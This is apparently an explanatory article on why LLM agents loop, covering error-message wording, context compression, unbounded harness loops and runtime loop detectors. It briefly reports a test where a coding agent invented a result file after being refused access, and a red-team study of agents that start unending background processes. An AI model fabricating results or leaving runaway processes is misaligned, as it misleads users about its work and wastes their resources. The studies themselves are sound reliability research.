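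The tool waits at most 90 seconds because many network proxies close a connection after 100 seconds of silence, and the assistant sends nothing to the user while a tool runs. At the cap, the tool returns `in_progress` as a normal result, since a slow build is not an error. Zuplo also had to rewrite the prompt to instruct the model to call the tool once, and to call again only if it gets `in_progress`. The old instruction was in two places, and leaving either copy would have encouraged the model to poll a tool that already waits.

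For jobs that take minutes or hours, Zuplo recommends returning a job number immediately and resuming the agent when a notification arrives. None of this helps if the status is wrong, as it was for the agent that kept reading "RUNNING" after its command had finished. A capped wait would only have made that agent poll fewer times.

Zuplo reports that the editing cycle fell to about five steps. The company is describing its own product and gives no controlled comparison, but fewer model calls follow directly from the design.

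### Does clearer feedback reduce repeats?

Controlled evidence on this question is thin, and the results for very small models differ from those for larger ones.

*Feedback That Backfires* measures the effect of wording most directly, in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a choice of four candidate actions and compared its probabilities before and after adding a failed call and its error to the history. The share of probability on the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. On two of the models, they then varied how the history recorded the failure:

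- Shortening the error to a category name, or adding the tool's signature and a hint about the correction, had no detectable effect on the probability of repeating the call.
- Quoting the failed call inside the error message roughly doubled that probability.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no detectable effect.
- Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the increase. The bare text "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well as a fuller diagnosis.

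Removing the text of the failed call made these models less likely to repeat it, but better error messages did not. When a model with 500 million parameters ran 24 tasks on its own, replacing failed calls with descriptions lowered the share of failed actions that were exact repeats from 31% to 16%. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and the agent did not complete more tasks.

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They mainly measured whether the model took the right next action after a failed call. Sometimes the right action is to repeat the call. With the error left in its usual place, five of the first six models retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases, although a retry would probably have worked. Agents can therefore retry too little as well as too much, and clearer feedback should sometimes make them retry more.

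Adding one sentence of guidance to the error led five of the six models to act correctly more often after temporary and fixable faults. For a temporary fault, the sentence told the model that retrying the same call should succeed. This kind of test shows whether a model follows advice, but gives little evidence of whether it can diagnose an error unaided.

The placement of the advice also mattered. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its result and added a note with the same guidance to the user's earlier message, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after only 2% of errors it could not fix, down from 95%. When they kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model always stopped. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing failed calls from the history helps very small models. However, the note still contained the tool's name and arguments,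 so it left much of the text that a model might copy, and the models differed greatly in size.

The most direct count of repeated requests comes from a small test in which a coding agent, Qwen Code, had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the added notes, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests when it ran on Qwen3-8B and 3.8 on Qwen3-32B. It also invented a result file in a third of the runs on the smaller model and half of those on the larger. With the notes, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. These results come from only six tasks per model.

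Results on broader benchmarks were mixed. On ToolMaze, where tools fail in various ways, the notes raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks that also includes silently corrupted results, the notes made no measurable difference. The software that added the notes had to infer the kind of error from the error's text, and it gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the exact kind of fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher. It also delivered its guidance differently, so better information may not account for the whole gain.

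## How does shortening an agent's history make it repeat itself?

A clear error message can prevent a repeat only while the agent can still see it. On long tasks, the harness usually shortens the history, which may remove the message. This shortening, called context compression, makes loops more common in most of the models that researchers have tested.

Harnesses compress an agent's history because it may outgrow the context window, and because processing it again at every step takes a lot of compute even when it fits. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which the sessions that needed compression accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served. The median compression removed 72.8% of the context.

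### What one compaction removes

A compaction is a single round of compression. In the harness that Chen and colleagues used for CodeGym, it has four steps:

1. The harness estimates the length of the history and starts a compaction when it exceeds a threshold, normally 4,096 tokens.
2. It keeps the system prompt, the task and the six most recent messages.
3. The agent's own model writes a summary of everything in between. Its instructions ask for exact values, results from the environment and the actions already taken.
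4. The summary replaces the original messages, and the agent continues from there.

Suppose a coding agent has to run a script that needs a package called geofmt. The contexts below are invented.

| Moment | What the agent can see |
|---|---|
| Before the compaction | `install("geofmt")` → "no package named geofmt"; then a dozen messages about file paths |
| After the compaction | "The script needs geofmt, which is not installed. The file paths are fixed."; then the last six messages |

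The summary is accurate but omits the failed attempt. The obvious next step is `install("geofmt")`, which returns the same error. That makes it a looping action, although the agent cannot know it has already tried this. The error is now back in the recent history, so the agent will probably not try a third time straight away, but the next compaction may remove the error again.

Chen and colleagues express the problem as a limit on how much an agent can do. Two histories, one with the failed install and one without, can shorten to the same context, and the agent must then act the same way in both. Let $\delta$ be the lowest probability, given what the agent can see, that an action it takes after the first compaction is a repeat. An agent that takes $W$ such actions on average makes at least $\delta W$ looping actions. To keep its average number of looping actions at or below $\varepsilon$,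 it needs

$$W \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the agent can take at most 2.5 actions after the compaction. An agent that cannot tell repeated steps from new ones can therefore reduce its looping only by taking fewer actions. A summary that records what the agent has tried can lower $\delta$ if the model uses the record.

### Loop rates with and without compression

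Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same 300 CodeGym tasks with different limits on its history.

| History | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Full | 29.0% |
| Summarised above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Oldest messages dropped above 4,096 tokens | 65.3% |

Lower thresholds led to more loops, but most of the increase came with the first and mildest compression. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Near-duplicate calls became less common. This fits the geofmt example, in which the agent takes the same obvious step whenever its position appears to be the same.

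Larger Qwen models also looped more with summaries at 4,096 tokens. The rate rose from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, at 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with summaries. It may have used its history so little that losing part of it made little difference.

The Gemini models finished many tasks in a few steps, so the researchers lowered the compaction threshold for these models to 1,400 tokens. Many runs still ended before any compaction.

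| Model | All 300 tasks: full history | All 300 tasks: summaries | Tasks with a compaction: full history | Tasks with a compaction: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping increases 1.9 times when summarised runs that had a compaction are compared with full-history runs on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues give a figure of 2.9 times, but they compare those summarised runs with all the full-history runs, and tasks long enough to need a compaction produce more loops anyway. Even the 1.9 figure could be slightly too high, because a run that loops grows longer and so is more likely to trigger a compaction. The comparison over all 300 tasks avoids this problem and still shows an increase of 1.6 times.

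### Deleting the record of one call

Compaction removes old calls, adds new text and shortens the context all at once. To isolate the effect of losing a call, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs after a compaction, just before the model's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the most recent call and its observation and one without them, and sampled eight next actions from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included them and in 48.8% when it did not.

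This is strong evidence that losing a record causes repeats, because the two versions differed in nothing else. But a real compaction keeps the most recent messages and removes older ones, so its effect may be smaller. In a second test, at 150 points where the model had looped, deleting the record raised the repeat rate from 15.3% to 43.3%.

The second test also showed that the form of the record hardly mattered, and that a short note can prevent repeated calls nearly as well as the full text. The model repeated the call in 17.6% of samples when a single line giving the call and its result replaced the original record, and in 16.5% when the same line was inside the summary. When the model saw only the returned value, with no mention that the agent had made the call, it repeated the call in 18.9%.

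A third test suggests that the result is the most important part of the note. At another 150 points where the model had looped, the researchers went back to the moment before it first made the call. There, the model chose the call in 73.7% of samples. Adding a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it made no difference (73.9%). When the note also gave the result that the call would return, the share fell to 29.0%. Immediately after actually making the call, the model repeated it in 4.9% of samples. At the later point where it had looped in the original run, it repeated the call in 16.5% of samples, even with the full history restored. The record may lose some influence as more steps follow it, although part of this rise must come from choosing points where the model was known to have looped.

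### Why a better memory is not enough

Qwen3-8B loops in 29.0% of its runs even with its full history in context, so missing history cannot be the only cause of loops. Even a small chance of repeating a call at each step accumulates over a run. If an agent repeated an earlier call at 3% of its steps, independently each time, about 31% of its 12-step runs would contain a loop.

Chen and colleagues also reconstructed what was in the model's context at each step of its summarised runs. In 25.2% of runs, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In a further 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. The 25.2% figure is close to the full-history loop rate, which suggests that the summaries barely changed the model's existing tendency to loop but added a second source of repeats.

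If the second source of repetition is a missing record of past actions, a summary that lists those actions should help. The researchers tried this and several other ways to shorten the history. Retrieval memory stores older steps outside the context and brings back relevant ones. ACON uses summarising instructions that its developers refined by studying runs that failed only when the history was compressed. LLMLingua-2 is a small model that deletes less important tokens from the original text.

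| How the harness shortens the history | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Retrieval memory | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| ACON | 46.3% | 29.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 46.7% | 23.7% |
| Summary with a trace of every executed call | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |

The two explicit lists did no better than the standard summary. Most of these methods had a single run of 300 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neither 52.0% nor 62.7% is clearly different from 57.3%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured list of actions led to loops in 64.4% of the runs that had a compaction, more than any other method.

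These results are hard to reconcile with the deletion tests, in which one line about a past call prevented most repeats. Perhaps the model overlooks the relevant line in a long list. The list may also be wrong or incomplete, since the same small model writes it. Or the list may include the calls but too little of their results, so the agent would still have a reason to repeat them. Each problem would need a different fix, and the loop rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

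### The same state before and after a compaction

Comparing whole runs mixes the effect of a compaction with the runs' other differences. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* by continuing the same run in two ways. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks through the interfaces of simulated apps, such as a payment service and a music player. The agent ran on MiniMax-M3, which also wrote the summaries, using a method adapted from the open-source agent OpenClaw.

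At each of 590 compactions, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions. In some continuations the agent still had the recent history word for word, while in the others it had the new summary and only the latest turn. They ran three or five continuations of each kind per compaction, 4,640 in total.

The summary immediately led to more errors. At the first action, the agent had about 11 more actions blocked and made about 3 more repeated calls per 100 continuations. The increase in repeated calls was larger at the second action, and both increases stayed above zero for all five actions. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first acts without something it used to know, then repeats earlier work to recover it. Wrong details in a summary can have a similar effect. In one case, an incorrect variable name caused an execution error.

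Because the task, state and model were the same in both versions, this is good evidence that compaction itself causes repeats. Some of the extra repeats may not be loops, since Min and colleagues matched calls without comparing their results, and a repeated call may have returned new information. The test also measures the effect of only one more compaction. If the run had already been compacted, even the version that kept the recent history word for word began with the earlier summary instead of the original messages.

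Summaries can also keep an agent working after it has finished. The researchers sampled the agent's next action ten times at the point just before each run ended. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with summaries and a limit of about 2,000 tokens, in 66.6% with the full history, and in 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest turns instead of summarising them. The agent seems to detect more easily that it has finished when it has its actual last steps rather than a description of them.

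Dropping old turns also matched or slightly beat summaries on task success in 147 development tasks, at limits from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It was much worse only at the tightest limit. Min and colleagues point out that AppWorld lets an agent look up lost information again. But on 168 separate test tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the agent solved 71.4% with OpenClaw's summaries and 63.7% with old turns dropped. The advantage of keeping recent turns verbatim is therefore uncertain.

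The researchers then used their counts of blocked and repeated actions to improve the summary-writing instructions. They generated several summaries at the same compaction, ranked them by how many extra errors and repeats followed, and had a model rewrite the instructions after seeing the best and worst. With the new instructions, the agent solved 77.1% of the test tasks, compared with 85.7% without compression. Better summaries can therefore recover much of the performance lost to compression. However, the new instructions spell out some of AppWorld's commands, which may account for part of the gain. The published results include success rates and run lengths but no new count of repeats.

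### What lost information costs to recover

An agent that keeps looking up lost information may still complete its task, so success rates can hide the extra work. Liu (2026) measured that work in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, using a planning exercise with ten tasks and a limit of 24 turns. Three of the agent's four tools look up information and the fourth carries out a task, so the two kinds of call are easy to count separately. Liu shortened the history to about a fifth of its length by dropping the oldest turns.

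In the harder of two settings, GPT-5.5's lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run when its history was shortened, and its completion rate rose from 80% to 85%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lookups rose from 22.2 to 55.1, and its completion rate fell from 83% to 72%. Qwen3.7-Plus made only 2.9 more lookups, which could be due to chance. With ten runs per condition, none of the changes in completion rate was statistically significant. The number of attempts to carry out a task barely changed for any of the three models.

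With a shortened history, DeepSeek made 72.9 calls of all kinds. When Liu restored facts the agent could look up, such as which tasks depend on which, the total fell to 35.8. Restoring what the agent had learned only by trying, such as earlier failures, lowered the total to just 69.0. With a summary that kept the observed facts within the same token limit, the agent made 19.5 lookups, about as many as with the full history. The extra calls therefore came mainly from losing facts the agent could look up.

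An agent can make more lookups when its summary contains false facts than when it has no summary. This happened with DeepSeek, whose lookups rose from 20.4 to 31.9 per run when Liu replaced the retrievable facts in its summary with made-up ones about tasks and resources that did not exist. With GPT-5.5, false facts also led to more lookups than real ones, but not more than no summary.

The harm from shortening the history also depends on the environment. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, dropping old turns did not increase lookups. This is weak evidence that compression is harmless there, because the agent completed only about a tenth of the tasks even with its full history.

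Liu counts all lookups, including first requests and checks on something that has changed, so a threefold rise does not mean three times as many loops. But the results help interpret the CodeGym figures, because the exact rule also flags an agent that rereads a fact it has lost. Some of the loops that compression adds must be useful recoveries of this kind, while the rest repeat steps that had already proved useless, and a loop rate counts both.

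### How far do these tests resemble deployed agents?

The three studies agree that removing information leads to extra calls, but they measure different things.

| Study | Comparison | What counts as a repeat | Length of the shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whole runs with and without compression; one decision with and without a record | Same call and same observation | Thresholds of 1,400 to 8,192 tokens |
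| Min and colleagues | Continuations from the same state, before and after a compaction | Same call, whatever it returns | At most 16,000 tokens in related tests |
| Liu | Whole runs with old turns dropped, then with some facts restored | None; all lookups count | About a fifth of the run so far |

The restored-state design gives the cleanest evidence about the effects of a real compaction, but it follows the agent for only five actions. The CodeGym runs show how often loops occur over a whole task, though mostly in small models.

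All three shorten the history much earlier than deployed agents usually do. According to Satish and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent Cline compress by default at 90% of the context window, GitHub's Copilot CLI at 80% and Google's Gemini CLI at 50%. With a 200,000-token window, an agent that compresses at 90% would do so at 180,000 tokens, about 44 times the main CodeGym threshold. Qwen3-8B's CodeGym transcripts averaged about 24,000 tokens with the full history, so such an agent would normally finish the task before compressing anything. The 57.3% loop rate therefore doesn't show how often that agent would loop.

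The number of times an agent's history is compacted probably matters more than the token threshold that triggers compaction. Satish and colleagues tested compression on real software bugs, with thresholds of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for one Qwen model. Doubling the threshold cut the average number of compactions per attempt from 4.85 to 1.15. When the harness summarised the history, the share of bugs fixed rose from 50.7% to 62.7%, although this comparison covered only 25 bugs. The researchers did not count loops, but they found that clearing old tool outputs after every step led to 10–27% more model calls, possibly because the agents were fetching the same information again.

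The prompts in some of these tests are more realistic than the thresholds. Min and colleagues used the summarising instructions from OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent. Hermes keeps a numbered list of completed actions and begins each summary with an instruction not to repeat them. MiniMax-M3 solved 65.2% of the AppWorld test tasks with the Hermes instructions, fewer than with OpenClaw's simpler ones. The comparison didn't measure repetition, but it gives no evidence that a list and a warning are enough to prevent it.

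A larger context window could raise or lower loop rates. The agent compacts its history less often, so it loses records less often. But each compaction has to condense hundreds of steps instead of a dozen, which makes the summary more likely to omit a failed attempt from early in the run. None of these four studies provides loop counts from sessions longer than 100,000 tokens, which would be needed to measure which effect is stronger.

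## When does the loop come from the surrounding program or from other agents?

Besides shortening the history, a harness can make an agent repeat itself through its rules for what to do next. After each model response, it runs the model again, starts another agent or stops. If the rules lead back to an earlier step and nothing limits how often, the run can continue indefinitely even when every model response is reasonable.

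### Paths that lead back to their start

Suppose a support system has a billing agent and a refunds agent, and a customer wants a refund for a charge that the bank is still investigating. The billing agent hands the request to the refunds agent because it concerns a refund. The refunds agent hands it back because its instructions leave disputed charges to billing. The request keeps passing between them because both agents follow their instructions, and each set of instructions assigns it to the other agent.

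A retry rule or a checker can create the same kind of path. The examples below are invented.

| System | Path that repeats | Limit that misses it | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry rule | Model writes a plan → harness cannot parse it → harness asks for the plan again | A timeout on each model call | A cap on attempts per plan |
| Handoff | Billing agent → refunds agent → billing agent | A turn cap that restarts at each handoff | A count of handoffs that travels with the request |
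| Checker | Writer submits a draft → checker asks for a revision → harness starts the writer again | A turn cap on each run of the writer | A cap on the number of drafts |

In the checker example, the writer's turn cap ends any single run that goes on too long, but the harness then starts a new run with the count at zero, so the cap never limits the number of drafts. An effective limit has to apply at a step that every repeat goes through, such as when the harness restarts the writer. Ordinary code also has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to "stop when the draft is good enough" leaves the decision to a model, and the model's judgement may be what keeps the loop going.

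### Infinite agentic loops

*When Agents Do Not Stop* calls this failure an infinite agentic loop, which it defines as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers actions that are costly or make the stored state grow, without an effective stopping bound. "Infinite" refers to the missing bound, so a run may still end quickly if the model happens to give the right kind of answer. The definition excludes an agent that makes no progress in a properly limited run, because that failure isn't visible in the source code.

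One example is in Bisheng, an open-source project with code for calling models from the company Moonshot. The code runs the model and checks why its output ended. If it ended with a web search call, the code adds that call and a tool message to the history and runs the model again. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls. A `break` statement exits only the inner loop that handles individual tool calls, so the outer loop keeps running. This path has no timeout or cap on tool calls, and the history sent to the model grows each round.

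Two other projects have unlimited retries. The planner in LiteRAG keeps asking a model for a plan until the reply parses and passes a check. The code ignores parsing errors, so a model that always gets the format wrong would receive the same request forever. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and trying again. That is sensible for one empty reply, but the code keeps retrying for as long as the replies are empty.

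### How IAL-Scan finds a missing bound

To find such faults before anyone runs the program, the researchers built IAL-Scan, which analyses Python source code. A simple search for repeating code would flag many harmless programs and miss paths that a framework creates. A framework is a library that supplies much of the harness, and a developer may register a tool in one file and let the framework call it from another. IAL-Scan therefore reconstructs the connections in several steps:

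1. It collects the relevant parts of the program, including model and tool calls, changes to the history, retry rules, exits and limits. Models of eight common frameworks supply the connections that the code does not state directly, such as handoffs.
2. It builds a graph, which the researchers call the Agentic Loop Dependence Graph. The nodes are costly calls, growing state, the conditions that decide whether to continue, and the functions or workflows that contain them. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can lead to the second.
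3. It looks for groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other, and for single nodes with an arrow back to themselves. Either one means that execution can return to where it started.
4. It keeps the groups that an agent can actually enter and that contain costly calls or growing state. It discards routine repetition, such as code that reads search results page by page.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count.
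6. GPT-5.5 reviews the ambiguous cases and can remove a warning, but cannot add one.

In the Bisheng code, the graph has a path from the continuation check to the model call, then to the step that extends the history, and back to the check. The graph also includes the exit, but the model controls it, so IAL-Scan reports the path as unbounded.

### What the scan found

The researchers scanned 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 warnings. Two of the researchers read the code behind each warning and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

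| Confirmed failure | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Message that re-enters the system | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Failures were confirmed by finding an unbounded path in the code, not by observing an agent run without end. The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but this percentage doesn't measure how often agents loop, since a project with a missing bound may never loop in practice and a fully bounded one may still loop often before reaching its limits. LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 failures. Without the number of scanned projects that use each framework, this doesn't show that these two are riskier than the others.

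The true number of unbounded paths is probably higher. The researchers also searched the 264 projects with the coding agent Codex and a plain language model. They checked the places that these tools flagged and IAL-Scan did not, and found 7 more failures. They describe checking the 74 warnings by hand, but not the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 had removed, which may include other failures.

The filtering step's results also vary between runs, which the headline precision does not reflect. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With the check for whether a limit covers the path switched off, IAL-Scan found 60 of the 68 failures, the same number as in the worst ordinary run, so it is unclear whether removing the check caused the drop. The evidence for modelling the frameworks is stronger, because warnings rose from 74 to 276 without it and nearly all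 the extra ones were false.

Codex found 50 of the 68 failures and the plain model found 23, and both raised many more false alarms than IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 are all failures it had found, and because the researchers limited the time or text available to the other two. Codex hit its three-minute limit or an error in 75 projects.

### Why a framework's step limit may not be enough

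Most agent frameworks let developers limit how long an agent runs. LangChain has `max_iterations`, and its documentation warns that disabling this limit can lead to an infinite loop. CrewAI has `max_iter`, and LangGraph has a recursion limit on the steps a workflow can take. The OpenAI Agents SDK has `max_turns` and raises an error when a run exceeds it. AutoGen lets developers set a maximum number of turns or a condition that ends a conversation, such as a particular message.

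These settings help only if they apply to the path that repeats. All 68 failures in *When Agents Do Not Stop* lacked a strong bound on that path. A developer may omit the limit, switch it off, set it too high to have any practical effect, or apply it to the wrong part of the program. A loop that stops only when an agent writes "finished" also lacks a reliable limit, because the agent may never write the word.

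Limits on different layers of a program also multiply. Suppose a checker can ask for up to $R$ drafts, the writer can take up to $T$ turns per draft, and the harness can make up to $A$ attempts at each model call. The largest possible number of attempts by the writer is

$$N = R \times T \times A$$

Limits of 5 drafts, 20 turns per draft and 3 attempts per turn allow 300 attempts in total. If a job scheduler also restarts the whole task up to four times after a failure, the task can run five times, for a total of 1,500 attempts, although no single limit is above 20. The total is unlimited if any layer has no limit. A shared budget avoids this. The harness could allow 150 attempts for the whole task and subtract one for each attempt, whichever agent or retry rule triggers it.

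The researchers similarly recommend that frameworks set default budgets, carry them along the entire path and warn developers about cycles that no budget covers. They also recommend limiting the size of the history, because a growing history can fill the context window before the agent reaches its turn limit.

Limits can be hard to find even when they exist. All six of IAL-Scan's false alarms had an effective limit elsewhere in the program, such as a counter outside the repeating code or a framework's default setting. A person reading the code could easily miss such a limit too, or see one and wrongly assume that it covers everything.

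A well-placed limit still does not distinguish a stuck agent from one that needs more time. It has to be high enough for difficult tasks, so an agent that gets stuck early can waste most of its allowance. Nearly all of RepairAgent's failed runs used their full allowance. Step limits therefore work best as a backup to a detector that checks for repetition during the run.

### Agents that keep triggering activity

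A limit on one run is even less useful when several agents exchange messages. Suppose two agents share a chat channel and each has instructions to answer every message. One thanks the other, the other replies that it was no trouble, and the first answers that too. Each reply is a separate run that ends normally after one turn, so neither agent comes near its turn limit. The loop passes through the chat service, so the limit has to apply to the conversation, for example by capping how many messages the agents can send before a person writes one. MAST's figures for step repetition come from multi-agent systems, but they don't separate repetition caused by a model from repetition caused by the way messages travel between agents.

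*Agents of Chaos* tested agents in a setting with many ways for the surrounding program or other agents to cause a loop. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents on two Discord servers and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock, and could use a shell with no tool restrictions. The failures included action loops and uncontrolled use of resources, and one of the eleven case studies is about looping that wasted resources.

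The agents could also become active without a new message. OpenClaw, the software that ran them, by default starts a turn every 30 minutes and prompts the agent to follow a checklist in a file. Users call this a heartbeat. If nothing needs attention, the agent gives a fixed reply that the software hides. The agent can edit its own checklist, so an entry it writes in one turn can create work for every later heartbeat. If every heartbeat ran, an agent would have 672 of them in two weeks. An expiry date on each checklist entry would stop this repeated work, but a limit on the length of each turn would not.

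OpenClaw also supports scheduled jobs, which run at set times and can run outside the agent's main session. The unending background processes that the agents started at users' request pose a similar problem, because they can run without further model calls. The agent or the harness should therefore set a time limit for each process when starting it.

In practice, the agents seldom used these features to work independently. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run because of software faults, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. Even after an update fixed some of the faults, the researchers did not see agents organise long tasks this way without explicit instructions. The study shows that loops and runaway processes can occur in a realistic deployment, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the participants were looking for failures.

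### Why a spending alert is not a bound

A budget in money covers every path that costs money, including ones the developer overlooked, but it works only if the harness checks it before each call. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a model call within minutes, while the cost appears in billing data a day later. An alert based on the bill could therefore arrive long after a fast loop has spent the money. A harness can avoid this delay by estimating each call's cost from its token count and refusing the next call once the total reaches the budget.

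Limits on individual requests can also fail to control the growing cost of a long run. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, gives an example in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 for the first to $0.50 for the hundredth. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn, the 100 turns cost about $25. No single request looks expensive, and the total becomes a serious problem mainly when many such sessions run at once.

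OWASP calls the wider risk unbounded consumption, in which an application does not properly control the resources it uses. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the category rose from tenth place in the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list. The category also includes deliberate attacks, such as running up charges with a stolen access key, so its rise does not show that accidental loops have become more common.

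SC Media also describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint. A research agent without a call budget or a depth limit made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and an automatic stop for runs that branch into too many subtasks, it made one call for $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price per call for the demonstration, so neither total is an estimate of real costs. A run that stops after one call also costs little even if the agent has found nothing useful.

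## How can a loop be detected while the agent runs?

Many harnesses run a repetition detector while the agent works and keep a step limit as a backup. The simplest detectors compare recent tool calls, which takes almost no computing time. Others compare the states of a web page, or have a model judge whether the agent is making progress. Some use statistics to try to predict a loop before any step has visibly repeated.

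### Matching recent steps

Chen and colleagues' exact rule needs only one match. Interrupting the agent at every match would often stop useful work, so deployed detectors wait for several. The detector in OpenHands is on by default and looks for five patterns in the history since the user's last message.

| Pattern | Documented threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action, same observation | 4 times |
| Same action, an error each time | 3 times |
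| Consecutive messages from the agent without progress | 3 messages |
| Two different steps that alternate | 6 cycles |
| Errors because the context window is full | "Repeated" errors |

The threshold for alternation is probably a mistake. An older version of the OpenHands source code compares the last six actions and their observations, and it detects a loop if the first, third and fifth match each other and the second, fourth and sixth do too. That is six steps but only three cycles (A, B, A, B, A, B). For the last pattern, the same code requires ten attempts to shorten the history with nothing else in between.

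A detector's results also depend on which steps it treats as the same. OpenHands compares actions by tool, content and the thought the agent wrote before acting, according to its documentation. Including the thought can hide a loop. The *MIRAGE-Bench* agent that clicked a missing element three times gave a different reason for each click, so OpenHands would not treat the clicks as the same.

For shell commands, the older code compares only the command and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. A changing timestamp in the output therefore does not prevent it from detecting a repeated failure, but four identical progress checks that print 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would count as a loop. The current documentation describes comparing the observation's content instead, which would reverse both results.

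The coding agent Crush counts repeats in a sliding window, so they need not be consecutive. The code in *loop_detection.go* works in three steps:

1. For each of the last ten steps, it turns the tool's name, input and output into a hash, a short code that is practically unique to that text.
2. It counts how often each hash occurs.
3. It reports a loop if any hash occurs more than five times.

This detector fires when an agent makes the same failing call in six of ten steps, whatever it does in the other four. It never fires when an agent strictly alternates between two steps, because each accounts for only five of the ten. It also cannot fire before the tenth step.

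OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has an optional loop detector. According to OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, it counts a repeated call only if the model had already received the result of the earlier one. If a model issues five identical searches in a single turn, they add one to the count, because the model wrote them all before receiving any results.

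A call to the same tool with different inputs resets this count, but calls to other tools do not. An agent that alternates between `open("log.txt")` and `search("timeout")` therefore raises the counts for both tools. An agent that alternates between `click("Next")` and `click("Back")` keeps resetting the count for `click`, so its loop goes undetected.

By default, OpenRouter compares the inputs of tool calls but not their results, so a developer may have to adjust the comparison for each tool. The `loopKey` setting can, for example, make the comparison ignore capitalization in search queries or exempt a status check. It can also leave out a timestamp that changes with every call and would otherwise hide the loop.

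OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a simpler rule, which compares each call only with the one before it and ignores results. The third identical call in a row triggers a warning, and the twentieth ends the turn. Tools that wait or poll are exempt. Any different call resets the count, so the rule misses every oscillation. OpenClaw has since retired a separate guard that started after each compaction, when agents are especially likely to repeat themselves. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, part of a Python library for building agents, detects oscillation at the fourth call of A, B, A, B.

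### Three detectors on one trace

In the invented trace below, a coding agent fixes two bugs and then gets stuck on a missing file. The detectors only record alarms, so the run continues after each one. For OpenRouter, the table uses the default threshold of three for refusing a call, assuming that the first call counts as one. The OpenHands results are based on the assumption that the agent gives the same reason for each identical call.

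| Step | Call and result | OpenHands | OpenRouter | Crush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `test()` → 2 failed | | | |
| 2 | `edit("a.py", fix 1)` → saved | | | |
| 3 | `test()` → 1 failed | | | |
| 4 | `edit("b.py", fix 2)` → saved | | | |
| 5 | `test()` → all passed | | False alarm | |
| 6 | `open("notes.md")` → no such file | | | |
| 7 | `open("notes.md")` → no such file | | | |
| 8 | `open("notes.md")` → no such file | Hit | Hit | |
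| 9 | `open("notes.md")` → no such file | Hit | Hit | |
| 10 | `open("notes.md")` → no such file | Hit | Hit | Miss |

The OpenHands detector fires at step 8, when the same action has failed three times. It does not fire during the test runs because their results differ and the agent edits a file between them.

The OpenRouter detector also catches the loop at step 8, but it first raises a false alarm at step 5. The three test runs have the same inputs, and the edits do not reset the count because they use another tool. The developer could exempt `test()`, but the detector would then miss an agent that repeatedly ran the tests without changing anything.

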